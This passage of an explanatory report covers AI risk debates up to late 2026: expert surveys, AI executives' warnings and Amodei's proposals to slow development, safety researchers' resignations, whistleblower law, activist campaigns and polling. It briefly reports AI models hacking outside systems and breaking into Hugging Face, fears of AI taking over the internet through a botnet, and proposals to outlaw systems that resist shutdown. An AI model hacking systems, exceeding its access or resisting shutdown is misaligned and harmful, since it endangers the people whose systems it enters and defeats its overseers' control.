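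Wording affected the dates even more. The researchers gave 2047 as the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey only one year before. Others were asked about machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and they answered 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one on the spot. The extinction figures probably deserve the same scepticism, and could be too high or too low. They do show that the worry was common in the field by 2023, even though about two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

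Later surveys are smaller. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general AI, and 70% opposed halting research on it until full control was possible. For a paper published the same year on why AI experts disagree, Severin Field surveyed 111 of them. He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot. Those least worried tended to be least familiar with such ideas. Field's sample is too small and informal to settle much, and familiarity might as easily result from worry as cause it. All three surveys also came before the summer of 2026, and opinion has moved since then, at least among people who follow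 policy. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described fears of imminent catastrophe in late November as higher than ever and warned that some safety advocates had given up on government too early.

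## Why do people who build AI warn about it?

Several heads of leading AI companies were already saying, before they founded those companies, that AI might destroy humanity. They usually justify building it by saying that somebody will do so anyway, so a careful developer should be among the first. Some of their employees have stopped believing this and quit. Others have stayed, but say in public that their employer doesn't yet know how to control what it is trying to build.

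### Founders who warned and then built

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was unusual in concluding that people should not build the technology at all. In April 2000 he published an essay in Wired, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. They worried him more than nuclear weapons did, because their products might copy themselves and because a small group could use them without a state's factories or rare materials. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030, and admitted that his own work might help to create the technology that replaces humanity. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The essay got a great deal of attention, but the industry continued its work. John Seely Brown of Xerox and the historian Paul Duguid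 replied that Joy had imagined technology advancing quickly while society stayed the same.

Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014, when he called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon". He had already invested in the London laboratory DeepMind, by his own account to keep an eye on it. After Google bought DeepMind, he helped found OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit counterweight. He later fell out with OpenAI, and in March 2023, the month he signed the pause letter, he registered a new AI company, xAI.

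Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, when the two fought in court. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman was still describing the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

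DeepMind's founders have been more measured. Demis Hassabis told The Guardian in 2023 that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who later joined Microsoft to lead its AI division, worries more about who gets hold of the technology. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he argued that powerful tools tend to become cheap and spread, that containing them looks nearly impossible, and that governments have to contain them anyway. In late 2025 he said Microsoft would stop work on any system that might escape human control.

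Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a more concrete fear, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The same essay opens with the diseases he expects AI to cure. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which makes it easier to understand why he doesn't want to stop building AI.

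### The case for a careful developer

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) contains the fullest recent version of the argument. He thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that does these things well and succeeds commercially shows others that they are possible. His argument rests on several assumptions, some of which have held up better than others.

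One assumption is that somebody will build the technology regardless. The founders of AI companies did much to make that true by adding competitors, even when they meant to be more careful. OpenAI began because its founders distrusted Google, Anthropic began because its founders had lost confidence in OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after quarrelling with OpenAI. The assumption is much safer in 2026 than it was in 2015, because the other Chinese and American laboratories would continue if any one of them closed. But they might not continue at the same speed, and the argument requires more than AI arriving someday. If Paul Christiano is right that a pause would be reasonably likely once everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, then whether someone else builds the technology depends partly on what those two companies choose to do.

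Another is that the careful developer will stay careful. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors went ahead. It committed instead to publish more about risks and to at least match its competitors' precautions, which is a weaker standard because it falls if competitors take fewer precautions. This doesn't prove that Anthropic is no more careful than the others, but it evidently changed its policy because of competition, which the policy was meant to withstand.

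There is better evidence that companies imitate each other. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. There are public examples too. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to its models' abilities. OpenAI published its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

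But competitors also copy a leading company's speed. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and a year later it was advertising a model that beat OpenAI's best. Amodei says a leading company has more influence over the others, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, though there is no way to check how the last five years would have gone without Anthropic.

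Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputes a different assumption, that careful work is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not believe the same methods will control a superintelligence. He complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards superintelligence and another towards precautions that won't be adequate when they get there. This assumption probably matters most, because even the most careful company in the industry can still be reckless if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

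### September 12, 2026

The heads of the biggest American AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on a Saturday, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12.30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

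None of them proposed to stop. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. Studying those would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls the models a gold mine for such research, and believes an extra year or two spent on it could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said they would need government help, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that the lead over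 China limits any slowdown, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes what he thought countries might agree on. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because experiments inside a data centre would be much harder for inspectors to count than missile silos.

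Altman attached fewer conditions. He promised OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators, and said it didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. His former adviser David Sacks dared the companies to slow down on their own, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know it had been a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

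### What the companies did next

The leading companies signed a one-page White House accord on September 29. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman had put off OpenAI's stock market flotation until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That was a real sacrifice, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

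Anthropic has the most detailed record of its actions. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company said it had used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

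Anthropic also introduced a waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who wants development to stop, was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, but decided that 85 would have been fairer than 50. If six more generations of models lie ahead once self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would total 84 days.

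A two-week wait per model makes little difference at the present pace. It could matter more later. In the scenario that the Cambridge researchers worked through in September, AI eventually makes a year's progress in five weeks, and two weeks would be a large share of that time. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and says it may get longer. But it binds only Anthropic, which can shorten it just when waiting would start to set the company back significantly.

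### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Employees began leaving over these questions long before the executives called for a slowdown. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

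They gave different reasons. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman the previous November, made no public complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build general AI safely. He founded his own company a month later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it got close to general AI. William Saunders, a safety researcher, said he had hoped to join something like the Apollo programme but came to feel he was working on the Titanic.

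Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for general AI. When he left in October 2024, he said that neither was ready, and nor was any other laboratory. He didn't present this as an accusation, and thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. He wanted to publish more freely, and said it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox why so few former OpenAI employees had spoken out. OpenAI asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and the agreement forbade them to mention its existence. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose about $1.7 million. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision, but Vox then published company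 documents that contained it and bore his signature. OpenAI released former employees from the terms within days, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

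The signatories argued that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell anyone. Employees could tell people, but confidentiality agreements stop them, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. Much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no company may take away earned equity in retaliation.
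- Employees can raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- The company supports a culture of open criticism, so long as employees protect trade secrets.
- If other channels fail, the company won't retaliate against employees who make risk-related confidential information public.

The last is the hardest for any company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves that the other channels had failed. A researcher who was wrong about a risk could still give useful information to a competitor or a hostile government. The signatories accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, and said that once there was an adequate way to raise concerns anonymously, employees should use it before going public.

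### Coxon, Hubinger and the resignations of 2026

People who left AI companies in 2026 did so for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter describing a world "in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and planned to turn to poetry. The same week, the economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared the company would face pressure to exploit what people had confided to the chatbot.

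Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 reached a far larger audience. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He said he was leaving the industry.

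Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, the best-known estimate from that week. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog.

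So a researcher who left, a manager who stayed and the chief executive described the danger in similar terms but disagreed, mainly about what to do. Coxon thinks taking part makes a bad race worse, while Hubinger apparently thinks he can do more from inside. Neither can easily show the other to be wrong, because both positions depend on what would happen at Anthropic and its competitors if people like Hubinger left.

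In July 2026, a larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, had already signed a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some signatories added personal comments much stronger than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

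### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law written for employees like these. It forbids developers of the largest models to punish or gag an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report.

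These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he would probably not have qualified, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but only if they report a suspected breach of the law.

A bill in Congress would go further. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody had broken a law. Companies could not use contracts to remove the protection. Anyone who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it was slow to act, sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

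European Union law protects more people. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive requires a suspected breach of the law, and someone at a laboratory in San Francisco may struggle to use it against an American employer.

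These measures would do little for someone who objects that the whole industry is moving too fast, because that is neither a breach nor a specific danger. The American ones also leave out disclosure to the public, the fourth principle in the 2024 letter. And no law can make competitors hire someone known for speaking out.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

Critics have long suspected that executives who call their product dangerous are boasting about it. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors both described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a prospectus is weak evidence of anyone's motives, because securities law requires companies to list what might go wrong and lawyers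 tend to include every risk they can think of.

The dates count against the simplest version of the theory, that the warnings are advertising. Altman and Musk were warning about AI before OpenAI existed, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. They can't have been advertising products that nobody had yet planned. They may still have kept up a sincere belief more readily because it turned out to be good for business. The market isn't much help in deciding. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, but they had fallen below their issue price the week before, and one morning's rise could have many causes.

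The evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models, which would have burdened small competitors. But OpenAI lobbied that same year to soften the EU's AI Act, it opposed a California safety bill in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with over $100 million to spend against strict regulation. OpenAI appears to praise regulation in general while resisting most specific proposals, which a company trying to shut out rivals with heavy rules would be unlikely to do.

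Anthropic is the harder case because it does support binding rules. It endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour regulation. The rules it has supported apply mainly to the largest developers, including itself, and spare start-ups. Dave Karpf, a political scientist, raises a better objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares. If everyone slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Governments would need to watch for this in any agreement, especially one that lets competitors coordinate. Karpf sensibly concludes that the industry should not set its own pace, and this holds whether or not Amodei is sincere.

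Anthropic has partly passed Sacks's test of slowing down without waiting for the government. It delayed for six weeks, much less time than it recommends to others.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees who hold shares have a reason to promote their company's technology and a stronger one to keep quiet about its failings. Kokotajlo expected to lose $1.7 million by keeping his right to speak. That makes him more believable than someone who loses nothing, although people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

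There are other reasons to doubt the warnings of people who quit. They may have lost an argument at work, and some go to competitors, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks. They are also unrepresentative, since employees who are worried enough to leave speak out more than those who are content to stay. Sceptics suspected Coxon too, but he denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had no obvious commercial reason to promote a company he had just accused of recklessness, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

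Their agreement should count for less than it seems to, because they are not independent observers. Anthropic attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, and many choose it for that reason, as Amodei's recruiting story shows. A thousand signatures from such companies are more like the support of a movement's members than the conclusions of people who each judged the danger separately. Employees could also sign the July statement safely because their bosses had signed it.

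Some of the employees' warnings describe what they saw, and others are predictions. Leike was in a position to know whether his team got its computers, and Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Documents and other witnesses can likewise confirm or refute the New York Times's report that warnings at OpenAI were brushed aside. Hubinger's 10% is a prediction. He knows the research as well as anyone, but no experiment produces that number, and equally expert people give figures far above and below it.

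Embedded evaluators are supposed to give the public better evidence than the word of employees or executives. In its first report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR concluded that models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

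## What do activists want done about general AI?

Most activists who campaign against general AI want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, at least until somebody knows how to control it. They disagree about whether the ban should ever end, and about whether to pursue it by lobbying, marching or blocking doors. Other activists focus on the surveillance, discrimination and exploited labour that AI already involves, and have long regarded talk of extinction as a distraction. The two groups now cooperate more than one would expect from their quarrels in 2023.

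### Lobbyists, marchers and hunger strikers

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, is by far the richest of the groups that worry about superintelligence. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants, but most of its money now comes from a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu, a novelty cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million and puts the institute's other income in 2023 at $624,714.

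This makes the institute unusually independent, even of Buterin. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that the sale of the coins raised about $500 million, though he had expected at most $25 million. He said he was no longer closely aligned with the institute because it had shifted from a broad range of existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. In early 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign in five American states with a budget of up to $8 million. That is a lot for a charity, but much less than the $125 million that a pro-industry political group funded in part by Greg Brockman of OpenAI had raised by the end of 2025, according to *What AI companies want*.

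ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded in London, wants governments to prevent anyone anywhere from creating superintelligence, which it defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Its staff brief legislators in person, and its website helps voters write to them. Miotti reported in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in Washington by March 2026. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives a later total of over 400 lawmakers in four countries, and lists more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. The British supporters make up less than a tenth of the two houses of Parliament, and endorsing a campaign commits a politician to much less than voting for a law. The group also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian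 Parliament. Its entry in the Bundestag lobby register lists donations as its main source of money.

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can make them safe and the public has a say. It organises lawful protests, and volunteers do much of the work in its national branches. In June 2025 about 60 people held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office because the company had released a new Gemini model without promptly publishing the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British legislators signed a letter from PauseAI making the same complaint. They apparently found this narrow accusation of a broken promise easier to support than a worldwide halt.

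StopAI, a small group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on general AI, and its members break the law to draw attention to their cause. They have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a public talk to hand Sam Altman a subpoena for their trial.

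Later that month OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from one of StopAI's co-founders. The other members had already broken with him, and they said they had warned the police and the AI companies. The episode was awkward for the whole movement, because someone who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone may not see why they should go no further than blocking a doorway. StopAI is committed to non-violence. There is also a practical argument against violence, since an attack on one laboratory would leave the others running and turn the public against the cause.

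In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, who had protested with StopAI, sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for 30 days and demanded that the company stop. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind, Trazzi for about a week and Sheremet for 16 days. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Hassabis made no such promise during the strike, but in an interview at Davos the following January he said he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined in, which is unlikely to happen. His answer may have had nothing to do with the strike.

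### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, its best-known demand since the pause letter. The *Statement* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after the launch. A later count was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

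This prohibition has no set length, unlike the pause proposed in 2023. It is also narrower, because companies could still build other AI, including the tools for medicine, energy and education that the signatories favor.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists many of them. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Among the clergy were American evangelical leaders and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI. Other signatories included former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Admiral Mike Mullen, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince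 Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Activists don't all seem to object to the same thing. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, considers autonomous machines smarter than people immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains of AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies" to sell advertising, and says this is what the companies mean by superintelligence. His complaint is valid, but it applies to products already on sale, which a ban on superintelligence would not remove.

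Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary safety requirement. Governments require companies to show that a medicine or a nuclear reactor is safe before they sell or run it, and a drug company knows which trials it has to pass. For this proposal, nobody has said who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how many dissenters would prevent one, or whether a poll could establish public buy-in. The definition of the AI systems it covers is also inconsistent. The statement's introduction describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement uses "most", a threshold a system could meet years earlier.

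Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. Scientists might also need to study a superintelligence before they could agree that it was safe, and the prohibition would prevent anyone from building one. Supporters can reply that weaker systems offer plenty to study, which even Dario Amodei now gives as a reason to slow down. They can also say that if the only way to test a superintelligence is to build it, and a failed test could kill everyone, nobody should run the test. Still, a law would have to regulate something that inspectors can measure before training ends, such as the amount of computing power, and the statement doesn't specify what that should be.

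### The quarrel over present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, are the best-known critics of this kind of activism. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper they published with co-authors in 2021, argued that large language models string words together without any grasp of meaning, absorb prejudice from their training data and use a great deal of energy. Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper, although the company maintained that she had resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

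The pause letter of March 2023 cited that paper to support its claims about risk. Within days, its listed authors published a reply. They agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made content, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the harm comes from particular companies that are now exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds hides those companies' responsibility and makes their products sound more impressive than they are. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data, label synthetic media and be accountable for what their systems do.

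They gave specific examples. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial software for classifying faces by gender misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams because a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a thief. Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour for reading descriptions of sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its models to avoid such material. The AI Now Institute in New York, along with unions and civil rights organisations, campaigns on similar cases and usually treats AI as a question of who has power over whom.

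Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing researchers in a letter does not imply that they endorse it. Bengio argued more fully that society can work on both at once, as it does with other problems, and that rules such as mandatory testing and liability would help with both. This seems right about many policies, but it does not really answer the complaint about attention, because a parliamentary committee that discusses extinction has less time to discuss face recognition.

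Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of that complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about discrimination or misinformation. Immediate harms remained the greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory, in which ordinary people who worry more about one danger must worry less about another. But the experiments tested the effect of a few headlines rather than years of campaigning. They also did not measure how legislators use their time or how foundations spend their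 money, and the two concerns probably compete more there.

A compromise on policy also cannot settle the factual disagreement over whether language models do more than parrot their training text. If they don't, nobody will lose control of them, and warnings about losing control are advertising. That part of the 2021 argument is harder to maintain now that these models can break into other companies' computers, but the part about workers and wrongful arrests does not depend on how capable the models are.

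### What they now sign together

The two camps won their first major victory together in the summer of 2025. Republicans in the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked laws on discriminatory hiring software as well as any on catastrophic risks, so unions, civil rights groups, parents' organisations and AI safety campaigners all lobbied against it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

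*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out the alliance's programme. Religious groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organisations drafted it in workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and published it on March 4, 2026 (Hardin, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, 2026). Its 33 principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the protection of family and childhood, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. One principle repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions. Others would outlaw systems that resist shutdown or autonomously improve themselves, deny AI legal personhood, require labels on chatbots, and make executives criminally liable for certain serious harms.

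Most of the principles concern harms that Gebru's side would recognise, and the rest of the coalition had to accept a list much longer than the 2025 statement. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, signed the declaration. In 2023 she had complained that Hinton failed to support people like Gebru when they took risks at Google. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen also endorsed it, as did PauseAI and ControlAI.

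The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, signed with reservations. It said it supported the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement. It wanted work at the centre of the debate, with stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also warned against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable. Its emphasis differs from that of campaigners who see automation mainly as a step towards superintelligence.

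The declaration's website gives totals of 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The second figure needs some care because the list in Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) includes several organisations twice, and its entries range from unions with hundreds of thousands of members to a travel website and a river club. Mustafa Suleyman is one of the individual signatories, although his division at Microsoft has a team with "superintelligence" in its name. He may believe the team will stop in time, or that the two conditions are loose enough for it to continue.

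### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities support a ban when a pollster describes it as lasting until the technology is safe, though the results depend a good deal on that phrase.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
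| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether superhuman AI should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% said it should |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely American voters | Whether to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |

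Gallup's question is the most informative because it includes something people would have to give up. Few people will say that a company should build a dangerous machine before anyone knows how to control it, so a question that includes this safety condition mostly measures agreement with the condition. In February the Future of Life Institute also asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. In one, people stay in charge, children are safe, privacy is strong and companies are held accountable for harm. In the other, AI develops quickly without heavy rules and the outcome is left to markets. Voters chose the first by 80% to 10%, but someone who cared only about children's safety would also have chosen it.

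The February poll of 1,004 people is also less precise than its size suggests. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a random sample of that size, presumably because it had to weight the answers heavily. The larger margin hardly matters when the gap in support is 60 points. The first vision had majority support among both Trump voters (73%) and Kamala Harris voters (89%).

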